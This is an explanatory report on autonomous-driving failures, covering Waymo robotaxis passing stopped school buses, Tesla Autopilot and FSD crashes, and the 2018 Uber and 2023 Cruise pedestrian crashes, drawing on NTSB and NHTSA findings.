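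These events did not have to be reported under the Standing General Order because the cars hit nothing. Much of the public evidence comes from cameras that Austin ISD installed on its buses in 2024. A city without such cameras could have had just as many violations and no record of them.

### Why the cars set off again

A robotaxi might pass a school bus because it failed to detect the signals, because it had the wrong rule about when to stop, because it wrongly decided to move again, or because remote staff gave it a wrong answer. Waymo's recall filing, which the agency published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), blames the decision to move again. Put in order, the account runs like this:

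1. The car detected the school bus and stopped, or began to.
2. The prediction software estimated what the bus and other vehicles were about to do. Waymo had changed its method in a release dated 20 August 2025, and the new method sometimes led the system to calculate that the car was in the way of the bus or of another "priority vehicle".
3. The software had an older feature, intended to be courteous, that kept the car from holding up such vehicles.
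4. The car drove on to clear the way, while the bus's lamps were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo says the courtesy feature was already in the software and had not caused this behaviour before. The problem began when a change in prediction started to trigger the feature in the wrong place. Testing only how well the new prediction method forecast other vehicles' movements could have missed this, because the problem appeared in the next stage, planning. The updated software gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way.

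According to Waymo, the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went on. (The Atlanta video has the same date, but Waymo named no city and said it had found the event through its own monitoring.) Engineers identified the behaviour in October after noticing that cars were passing buses more often. On 30 October, about six weeks after the release reached most of the fleet, a safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule.

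This explanation comes from the manufacturer. It fits the videos in which a car stops and then leaves, but it can't account for everything the school districts recorded.

| Who counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta's public schools | May to 11 November 2025 | 6 |
| Austin ISD | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 |
| Waymo, citations it linked to the recalled defect | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
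| Austin ISD, running total | to mid-January 2026 | 23 or 24 |

Atlanta's earliest cases came before the 20 August release, so it did not cause them. Austin's count of 19 starts on 19 August, more than five weeks before the first of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect. At least seven of Austin's violations are therefore missing from Waymo's count. Some may have happened before the new release reached most of the fleet. For others, Waymo may not have received the citation or may have attributed the violation to another cause.

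Some descriptions also point to other faults. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin ISD, told School Transportation News that the robotaxis treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop before passing. A car that never stops or slows down has probably failed to detect the signals or apply the rule. In the Atlanta videos, robotaxis crossed a double yellow line at least three times, as a car would if its software had classed the bus as an ordinary obstruction.

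Waymo's own actions suggest it had doubts about detection as well. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a company statement about collecting data with the district on "various light patterns". That data would be of little use if the cars already recognized the lights reliably. The recall update also included "other enhancements" for school buses that Waymo did not describe.

### The incident of 12 January 2026

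The best-documented violation happened on East Oltorf Street in Austin, about eight weeks after Waymo completed the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, reconstructs it from video. The street is undivided, with two through lanes each way, a left-turn lane and a 35 mph limit. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

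1. At about 7:55 a.m. a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lamps flashed and its two stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo robotaxi, coming the other way in the left through lane, stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
4. The robotaxi sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
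5. Another car passed in the eastbound lane to the robotaxi's right.
6. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The robotaxi drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same.

The robotaxi at first responded correctly, and better than the drivers around it. Its question to the remote worker suggests that the software had tentatively identified a school bus but had low confidence about the lamps. The planner then acted on one wrong fact from the worker, who did not steer the car or tell it to go.

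The NTSB has not published what the worker saw. A still image might have been taken between flashes of the lamps, or the picture might have been too small to show the stop arms from across the road. Four cars had also driven past the bus by then, which could have made it look as though the signals were off. Each explanation would need a different remedy, such as a longer video clip, a closer view or better training.

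The car moved while the stop arms were still out, so the design of the software matters too, whatever the remote worker saw. Waymo could require the car to keep waiting until its own camera data matches the worker's answer, or until a second worker confirms it. Some robotaxis would then get stuck behind buses with faulty lamps, but a delay of a few minutes matters much less than the risk of hitting a child.

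The recall update could not have prevented this violation if it did only what Waymo described, which was to stop the software from prioritizing courtesy to other vehicles over waiting for a school bus with active signals. The software was treating this bus's signals as inactive, so the new priority would not have made it wait.

NHTSA had asked about this possibility almost six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The first question was about the role of remote assistance and how the car or the remote staff decide that the car may proceed. The agency also asked for video of any remote help in each incident. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the January case was an exception or one of many. The NTSB is also examining a violation two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and has not yet determined a probable cause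 for either case.

### Waymo's case and the district's reply

Austin ISD asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper changes and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating," the district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, it said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service.

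Waymo bases its argument on a comparison with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. He also said that Waymo's cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. NPR noted that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's general claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. If that is right, taking the robotaxis off the road for eight hours a day could put more children at risk, to the extent that human drivers made those trips instead.

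A low rate of pedestrian injuries over all of Waymo's driving doesn't show how its cars behave around school buses, because encounters with them are a tiny part of that driving. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the filing gives no figures.

Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes of school buses a year, or nearly 200 per school week. In November 2025, Waymo's cars were averaging 1.5 a week, about 0.8% of the total. They were doing better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that encountered a stopped school bus in Austin. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered one, and Peña's claim can't be checked without that number.

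Even a favourable result wouldn't fully answer the district. According to Hafezizadeh, there were between 10,000 and 12,000 illegal passes a year before the cameras arrived, and the number then fell because there were fewer repeat offenders. People who get a ticket tend to stop passing school buses, but cars running Waymo's software kept doing so after the company had received repeated tickets. The average driver is therefore a lenient standard for Waymo, because the average includes people who have never been warned. The district's demand for a guarantee was unrealistic, since no driver of any kind can give one, but it could reasonably have asked for a pause until Waymo had shown that the new software worked.

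### Why a fix can pass its tests and fail on the road

Waymo reported "successful validation" of the update before installing it, which may well be true. A company usually tests a fix by replaying the recorded failures in simulation, with variations, to check that the car now behaves correctly. Such a test can show that engineers have removed the fault they found, but it doesn't cover faults they haven't found. If Waymo's engineers tested only whether the car still moved off out of courtesy, the update could have passed every test without showing them anything about wrong answers from Michigan.

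Tests with real buses help, but they cover few buses and conditions. In early December 2025, Austin ISD lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. Hafezizadeh said another two or three violations occurred after the session. A car park has no oncoming traffic, low sun behind a hill or impatient drivers overtaking on both sides, and seven buses can't represent every pattern of lamps in a district with 519. The session may have been meant to gather data rather than to approve the software.

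Detecting rare failures takes very large tests. If the updated software failed at one school bus in 1,000, a test with 100 staged stops would have a 90% chance of producing no failures. It would take about 3,000 stops without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 stopped school buses a week would commit about one violation a week. If Waymo's standard for passing was to do better than human drivers, the software could also pass and still break the law regularly.

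A later release can also undo a fix. The original defect arose when engineers changed how the software predicted other vehicles' movements, which caused an unrelated feature to malfunction. Any new version of the prediction or planning software could cause a similar defect, so Waymo has to repeat the school-bus tests for every release.

RQ26006 is meant to establish which of these things happened. Its aim, as quoted by Chen, is to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports". Most incidents came after the update, so something was still going wrong, but the update may still have helped. Austin's school year started about 13 weeks before 17 November 2025, and there were roughly 35 school weeks in the year after that date. Even if the update halved the weekly rate, most of the incidents could still have come after it.

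Austin's figures are consistent with a partial improvement. The district counted another four or five violations in the two months to mid-January. Excluding about three weeks of holidays, that is a little under one a week, compared with 1.5 before. With such small numbers, the drop could easily be due to chance.

NHTSA's own count would be more useful, but both the total and the number from Waymo are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the opening document. The public part of that document lists only eight citations from Austin. Many of the later incidents may therefore be known only from Waymo's records, and could have happened in cities where no school district was counting.

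Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If accurate, this is encouraging, because the period includes the end of one school year and the first months of the next. But few school buses run during the summer holidays in between, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it.

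## Why do Teslas on Autopilot or FSD hit vehicles and objects in their path?

Teslas on Autopilot have driven into a parked fire engine, lorries crossing the road and the end of a concrete barrier, in clear weather and without braking. Tesla had designed their emergency braking mainly to stop them from rear-ending other vehicles, and it had serious limitations even in those situations. In a later group of crashes, FSD kept driving when glare, fog or dust blinded its cameras, and warned the driver too late or not at all.

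### What the cars could brake for

The usual engineering explanation starts with radar's difficulty in telling a stopped vehicle from a sign or a bridge, since a moving car approaches all of them at the same speed. Most car radars of the 2010s could also barely measure height. From 100 metres away, the underside of a bridge five metres up is only about three degrees above the horizontal, so its echo looks much like that of a lorry parked beneath it. To keep their cars from braking for bridges, many manufacturers programmed adaptive cruise control to give little weight to objects that the radar had never registered as moving.

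People often apply this explanation to Tesla, but the federal reports on its crashes don't confirm it. The explanation is at best incomplete, because NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of its first Autopilot investigation, notes that Tesla also designed the system to avoid stationary objects when cruise control was on. Tesla's updates after October 2015 included braking for stationary objects in the car's path.

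Another general engineering weakness is that a single camera measures angles, not distances. A lorry 2.5 metres wide at 100 metres fills the same angle as a car 1.8 metres wide at 72 metres, so software that mistakes one for the other can misjudge the distance by more than a quarter. It can correct the estimate by using where the wheels meet the road or how fast the image grows. At 65 mph, the image of a stopped lorry 100 metres ahead grows at about 29% a second, while the image of a lorry moving at the car's own speed doesn't grow. But the software can use this growth only if it has detected and tracked the lorry.

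Early Autopilot cars used a Mobileye chip whose software classified vehicles by comparing them with a large set of images of the rears of vehicles. NHTSA reported that complex or unusual shapes could delay or prevent classification, and that the side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that set. The radar was designed for vehicles moving along the road in the same direction as the Tesla.

Tesla's emergency braking also required both the camera and the radar to detect a hazard before it would brake. This rule reduces false braking but makes the system miss more real hazards. If each sensor independently missed one hazard in ten, a car that required both to detect a hazard would miss 19 in 100. Braking when either sensor detected one would reduce that to one in 100, but the car would also brake for every false alarm from either sensor.

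Tesla's systems were not designed to respond to crossing traffic, and neither were other manufacturers'. An industry project for NHTSA tested automatic braking on crossing vehicles and reported in 2011 that the systems recognised the target "very late or not at all". When NHTSA later surveyed a dozen manufacturers, none said that its emergency braking was designed to brake for crossing vehicles in any model up to 2016. In NHTSA's track tests, a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes avoided most of the rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy car that crossed or turned across its path.

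The car can also speed up because its software fails to detect an object. Adaptive cruise control slows down for a vehicle ahead and returns to the driver's chosen speed when the lane is clear. If the software hasn't detected a fire engine in the lane, it treats the lane as clear.

### Four crashes that the NTSB investigated

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a lorry that was turning left across the highway. The car passed under the trailer at 74 mph, and the impact tore off its roof and killed its driver. The afternoon was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The NTSB found no record that the car's software had identified the lorry as a moving hazard or a stationary object.

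Tesla said after the crash that Autopilot had failed to distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky. Investigators couldn't check this explanation because the pictures they recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event. The classifier's reliance on rear views could explain the failure just as well.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash*, a trade-press summary, reports that the NTSB also found that Autopilot's design had permitted that overreliance. NHTSA had closed its own investigation eight months earlier without identifying a defect, because the systems had performed as designed, whereas the NTSB considered whether the design was good enough.

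A very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. A lorry pulled out of a farm's driveway just before dawn without fully stopping at the stop sign, and a Model 3 on Autopilot hit its trailer at 69 mph. The car again went under the trailer, and the driver died. He had switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact.

Tesla had more data on this crash. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla said that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" and that its detections never matched the radar's. The camera software may therefore have detected the truck some of the time, but emergency braking required the camera and radar to agree. Tesla also said it had not designed the warning and braking systems to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high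 speed.

A better detector might not have prevented the crash. The lorry was crossing at about 11 mph and the car struck the trailer just behind its middle, so the front of the lorry would have entered the car's path about two and a half seconds before the impact, when the car was some 80 metres away. If the car had detected the lorry only then, and had braked firmly after a one-second delay, it would still have hit the trailer at about 40 mph. To avoid the crash, the software would have had to predict, while the lorry was still rolling up to the stop sign, that it wouldn't stop. An attentive driver could have predicted this, and the NTSB concluded that such a driver would have seen the lorry in time to take evasive action.

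The NTSB again gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. It found that Tesla contributed by designing Autopilot in a way that let the driver disengage from driving, and by failing to restrict it to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla's manual described Autopilot as a system for limited-access highways without cross traffic, but this road had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. Tesla said that drivers decide where Autopilot is suitable and can use it safely on other roads if they stay attentive. The NTSB also blamed NHTSA for having no method of checking that manufacturers limit their systems to the conditions they are designed for.

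On 22 January 2018, a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. The fire engine was diagonally across the carpool lane of a motorway, with its emergency lights flashing, to protect the scene of an earlier collision. The Tesla was following a large vehicle in that lane at 21 mph. Three to four seconds before the impact, the large vehicle changed lanes to go round the fire engine. The Tesla no longer had a vehicle to follow, so it accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the system detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before the car hit the fire engine at 31 mph. It gave a warning, but the emergency braking never activated. Nobody was hurt.

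Engineers call this a cut-out and consider it difficult because the stopped vehicle comes into view late. The NTSB noted that several manufacturers' models had performed inadequately in European tests with stationary vehicles, even without a cut-out. Tesla's manual also contained a warning about cut-outs, especially above 50 mph.

Lack of time is a weak explanation for this crash. The Tesla covered about 35 metres in its last three seconds, and from 21 mph it could have stopped in about 17 metres, even with a one-second delay. The car had enough room to stop after the large vehicle moved out of the way, but the software accelerated for most of that time. It eventually detected a stationary object, so it wasn't ignoring such objects completely. The camera's data were unavailable, and nobody outside Tesla can say which sensor was late to detect it. The NTSB's probable cause was the driver's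 failure to respond because of inattention and overreliance on Autopilot; the system's design, which let him disengage from driving; and his use of it in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X left into the paved triangle between a motorway's main lanes and a left-hand exit. Traffic should not enter this triangle, and at its far end stood a concrete barrier with a crash attenuator, a metal cushion that absorbs the energy of an impact. The NTSB attributed the move to the vision software's limited ability to keep the car in the correct lane. The car then accelerated because it had detected nothing ahead, and it hit the attenuator at about 71 mph. The driver died.

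Tesla had not designed the collision-avoidance systems to detect an attenuator, and NHTSA didn't require it to. The crash therefore involved both a steering error and a gap in the emergency braking that should have made it less severe. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that Autopilot steered into the triangle because of the system's limitations, and that the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. Ineffective driver monitoring contributed to the crash, and the damaged attenuator contributed to the severity of his injuries. Another car had crushed the attenuator eleven days earlier, and the state had not repaired it. The driver would most likely have survived if it had been working.

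### From emergency scenes to 956 crashes

In its Mountain View report, the NTSB criticised NHTSA for failing to investigate Autopilot's design thoroughly. NHTSA opened a new investigation on 13 August 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit stationary police cars, fire engines and other vehicles attending earlier accidents, as in Culver City. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) shows that the agency was already planning to examine similar crashes elsewhere. It upgraded the investigation to engineering analysis EA22002 in June 2022, and by the end of August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been on.

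NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows how it sorted them.

| NHTSA's classification | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of traction | 53 | 92 | 145 | None listed |
| Unnoticed steering override | 55 | 56 | 111 | None listed |
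| Excluded: other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: cause or system use unclear | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Excluded: FSD Beta in use | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: other | 0 | 37 | 37 | None listed |
| All | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on 467 of the 956 crashes and set aside the other 489. It argued that the problem in those 467 was the combination of Autopilot and an inattentive driver, rather than a fault in the software alone. People often quote the 956 crashes as if Autopilot had caused them all.

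The exclusions could also have removed relevant crashes. NHTSA had too little information to assess 131 cases, four of them fatal, and some of those may have been Autopilot crashes of the same kind. It also excluded crashes that were another vehicle's fault, but it hasn't published the rule it used to identify them. A strict rule could exclude crashes like those at Williston and Delray Beach, where the NTSB listed the lorry driver's failure to give way first among the causes. One of NHTSA's examples of a frontal crash is a fatal collision at Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, in which a Model Y hit the side of a lorry turning across its path, so the agency evidently kept some crossing crashes, at least where an attentive driver had time to react.

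The evidence is also better for some crashes than for others. For the first 446, NHTSA examined video, Tesla's logs and data from event data recorders, which store a car's speed and the driver's inputs around a crash. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives, with video and logs for only some of them. The frontal group made up 32% of the first set and 13% of the second, but these figures can't establish an improvement because NHTSA assembled and checked the two sets differently.

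The 211 frontal crashes include the collisions at emergency scenes. Thirteen of them were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA lists 49 injuries, but its table counts injuries only for the first set of crashes, so the true total is probably higher. In more than half of the crashes that NHTSA could time, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. According to the agency, Autopilot met something it couldn't detect or plan for while the driver wasn't watching. Because neither braked, the car usually hit the obstacle at high speed.

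The other two groups have little to do with detecting obstacles. In the 145 traction crashes, drivers were using Autosteer on wet or otherwise slippery roads. The tyres lost their grip, and the car left its lane almost at once and often hit a barrier.

In the 111 override crashes, the driver appears to have turned off Autosteer without noticing. Pushing the steering wheel hard enough turns Autosteer off but leaves cruise control on, so the car holds its speed while nobody steers it. Of the 55 override crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. The rival systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it, whereas Autosteer resisted the driver and then switched off. A small correction in a Tesla could therefore turn Autosteer off while the driver thought the car was still steering.

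NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), reports the same pattern across all Tesla models and hardware versions. The December 2023 recall addressed driver warnings and monitoring, not the software that detects obstacles.

### When the cameras can't see

In mid-2021 Tesla began to stop using radar and to rely on cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. FSD now depends entirely on cameras to detect what is on the road ahead, so it has no other sensor to use when sun glare or fog obscures their view. Tesla therefore developed software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) calls this software the degradation detection system.

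In fog, the software must slow down or hand over to the driver before it detects an obstacle. If fog limits the view to 60 metres, a car travelling at 65 mph, which needs about 100 metres to stop, will hit a stopped vehicle in its path even if it detects the vehicle as soon as it becomes visible. The car would have to slow to about 48 mph to stop within the distance it can see.

Engineers have to choose a threshold for warning the driver, as they do for braking. A low threshold produces constant warnings, which drivers learn to ignore, but a high one delays the warning until it is too late. A blank patch in the image could be fog, a pale wall or an overcast sky, and the absence of other cars might mean that the road is empty or that the camera can't see them.

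NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) states that a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian in one of these crashes and that another crash injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. By March 2026 the agency had listed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

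The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla didn't report it to NHTSA until 27 June 2024. The delay alone doesn't show that Tesla broke the rules, because the company may have learned of the crash late. Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June, the day after it reported the crash. The timing suggests that the report prompted the update, but NHTSA doesn't claim that it did.

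In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD's software for detecting poor camera visibility either missed common conditions that were impairing the cameras' view or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Tesla estimated that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. An earlier warning could affect a crash without preventing it, since the driver still has to react. Even by Tesla's own estimate, the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA also thinks that gaps in Tesla's data may have led Tesla to under-report such crashes.

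In April 2025 Tesla told investors that it had developed a second improvement, "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. The public documents don't explain the method. In general, a camera's processor converts the sensor's raw measurements into a picture suitable for viewing and discards some detail in the brightest and darkest areas. A network that works from the raw measurements can use that detail. This could help a great deal with glare, but it is less promising for fog and dust, which scatter the light from an object before it reaches the camera. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

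At least one change in 2024 may have made the warnings easier to miss. Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA describes the change and asks Tesla for its reasons and any tests of its effect on drivers. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms. But a driver who has come to trust FSD and may be looking elsewhere is more likely to notice a sound than a yellow message.

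NHTSA upgraded the case to engineering analysis EA26002 on 18 March 2026. On 2 July it sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by 12 August. It asked for the software's counts of correct and false detections, and for the delay between recognising poor visibility and alerting the driver. It also asked how Tesla had reduced false braking in poor visibility since April 2023, whether the cars had missed more real hazards as a result, and whether Tesla intended to file a recall for any of its changes. NHTSA had not found a defect when it sent the requests.

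In the same letter, NHTSA lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla had posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk had posted that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA is interested in these statements because the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer see properly. A driver who believes the car can drive in a whiteout has little reason to take over when fog appears.

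### Would radar or lidar have helped?

The argument for adding radar or lidar is that they fail in different circumstances from cameras. Car radar uses waves about four millimetres long, which pass through fog because its droplets are only hundredths of a millimetre across. Modern radars can also measure height much better than those of the 2010s, which makes it easier to distinguish a stopped lorry from a bridge. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works without headlights or daylight, and it measures the distance to a surface without having to recognise the object. The side of a white trailer would return laser pulses even if the software had never been trained on side views of trailers.

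The argument for using only cameras usually starts from the fact that people drive by sight. Roads, signs and lane markings were designed for vision, and only a camera can read a brake light or a traffic signal. Extra sensors also cost money and can produce conflicting data. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice means either a crash or hard braking on an empty motorway. Supporters would rather put all the effort into one good sensor and a better neural network. Tesla has also claimed that its fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes, and that learning from this experience lets FSD react safely to any situation, however rare.

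The arguments for relying on cameras alone and for adding lidar or radar both have weak points. People drive using only their eyes, but they also crash in fog, and their eyes handle a low sun better than many cameras do. A large fleet collects examples of rare events, but training data can't restore detail that never reached the camera. Lidar also has trouble in thick fog and dust, because the particles reflect its pulses. Radar can detect an object through fog but may not show whether it is in the car's lane or beside it.

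The older crashes are poor evidence for putting radar back. The cars at Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach all had radar and still hit large vehicles. At Delray Beach, requiring the sensors to agree may have made things worse, which gives some support to Tesla's point about conflicting sensors. But a developer can also address that problem by changing the rule, for example by having the car slow gently when only one sensor detects an obstacle and brake hard when both do. Those crashes show the limits of one design, with one forward radar and the software of its time, but not what a current radar or a lidar would have contributed.

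The change to cameras did not end the older kind of crash. The Model Y in the Warrenton collision was a 2023 model, built after Tesla had begun to drop radar, and it hit a crossing lorry much as the Williston car had seven years earlier. This suggests that crossing traffic is a problem of prediction and planning as much as of sensors, though the published summary does not include what the car detected.

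The nine poor-visibility crashes are more damaging to Tesla's position. In those conditions, a camera-only car has nothing else to rely on, and the software meant to compensate gave late warnings or none. The crashes are good evidence that this safeguard was inadequate in those cars. To conclude that radar would have prevented them, an investigator would also need to know whether radar could have detected each obstacle and whether the software would have braked for it. A pedestrian, for example, returns a much weaker radar echo than a car. Without mileage figures, nine crashes also can't show whether FSD has become more or less dangerous in fog since 2021, particularly as Tesla has rewritten most of the driving software in that time.

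Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. Its contents aren't public, and the title doesn't show whether it is, for example, an engineer's warning against dropping radar or an account of a few cases in which radar helped. NHTSA has asked for the e-mails, test records and safety assessments behind it.

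Engineers could learn more from a direct comparison than from crash reports. They could drive the same model towards the same obstacles in fog, glare and dust, with and without radar, and measure how far away it detected them and how often it braked unnecessarily. NHTSA requested similar data in its July letter, asking how far away each version of the system since 2020 can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how accurately it measures their speed. Those versions include the ones from before and after Tesla stopped using radar. If Tesla has the measurements, they should show how much detection range the cars lost in bad visibility without radar, or whether better camera software made up the difference.

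## What went wrong in the Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023?

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into the robotaxi's lane. It stopped briefly, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Both cars' sensors had detected the pedestrian in good time. Uber's software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would enter the car's path. Cruise's software lost track of the woman as she fell, misidentified where the car had hit her, and drove on.

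The timeline of the Tempe crash comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB's investigators had the car's recorded data. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with officials. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator. Exponent's analysis calls for more caution than the NTSB's because Cruise paid for it and supplied the data. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet-law centre, also noted that Exponent often works with defendants and that the published version of its report is heavily redacted.

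### Herzberg's last six seconds

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's software was driving north on Mill Avenue at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. The car had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across the road from the median on the car's left. There was no crosswalk, but street lamps lit the road.

| Seconds before impact | Class the software gave her | Path it predicted for her | The car's response |
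|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying where she was | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying where she was | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Staying put or along the left lane, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying where she was | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
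| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying put, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly in the last second and a half, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

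Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians and so built up a record of their speed and direction.

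Each time the class changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. A single position doesn't show which way something is moving, so the software usually predicted at first that she would stay still. If the class stayed the same until a later measurement, the software had a short history of her positions and a goal for her, and it predicted that she would travel along the left lane like a car or a cyclist. For example, it classified her as a vehicle from 4.2 to 3.9 seconds before the impact, but she walked only about half a metre in that time.

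Judging by the width of the lanes, Herzberg walked about 9 metres across the road in the 5.6 seconds. A record of her positions alone, without an object class, would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane. The plan to steer round her also depended on her standing still, because she was walking to the right, the side on which the car was due to pass.

The NTSB doesn't explain why Uber discarded an object's history when its class changed. One possible reason is that a tracker can confuse two objects that pass close together, such as a car and a cyclist, and join their positions into one false path. Discarding the history avoids that error, but the prediction then depends on the class staying the same. A person pushing a bicycle is an obvious case where the class may keep changing.

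Uber had plenty of warning that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. The company trained operators for this on a closed course, with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. But its software could not represent crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian's goal.

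With a correct prediction, the car would not have needed emergency braking. It was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and could have stopped in that distance by braking at 2.7 metres per second squared, a comfortable rate for passengers.

### The rule that held back the brakes

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms and expected the operator to deal with real hazards. But the car did not alert the operator when this delay began.

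If the danger remained after that second and the software could still prevent the collision within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it couldn't prevent the collision, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gently, even though braking hard could have made the crash less severe.

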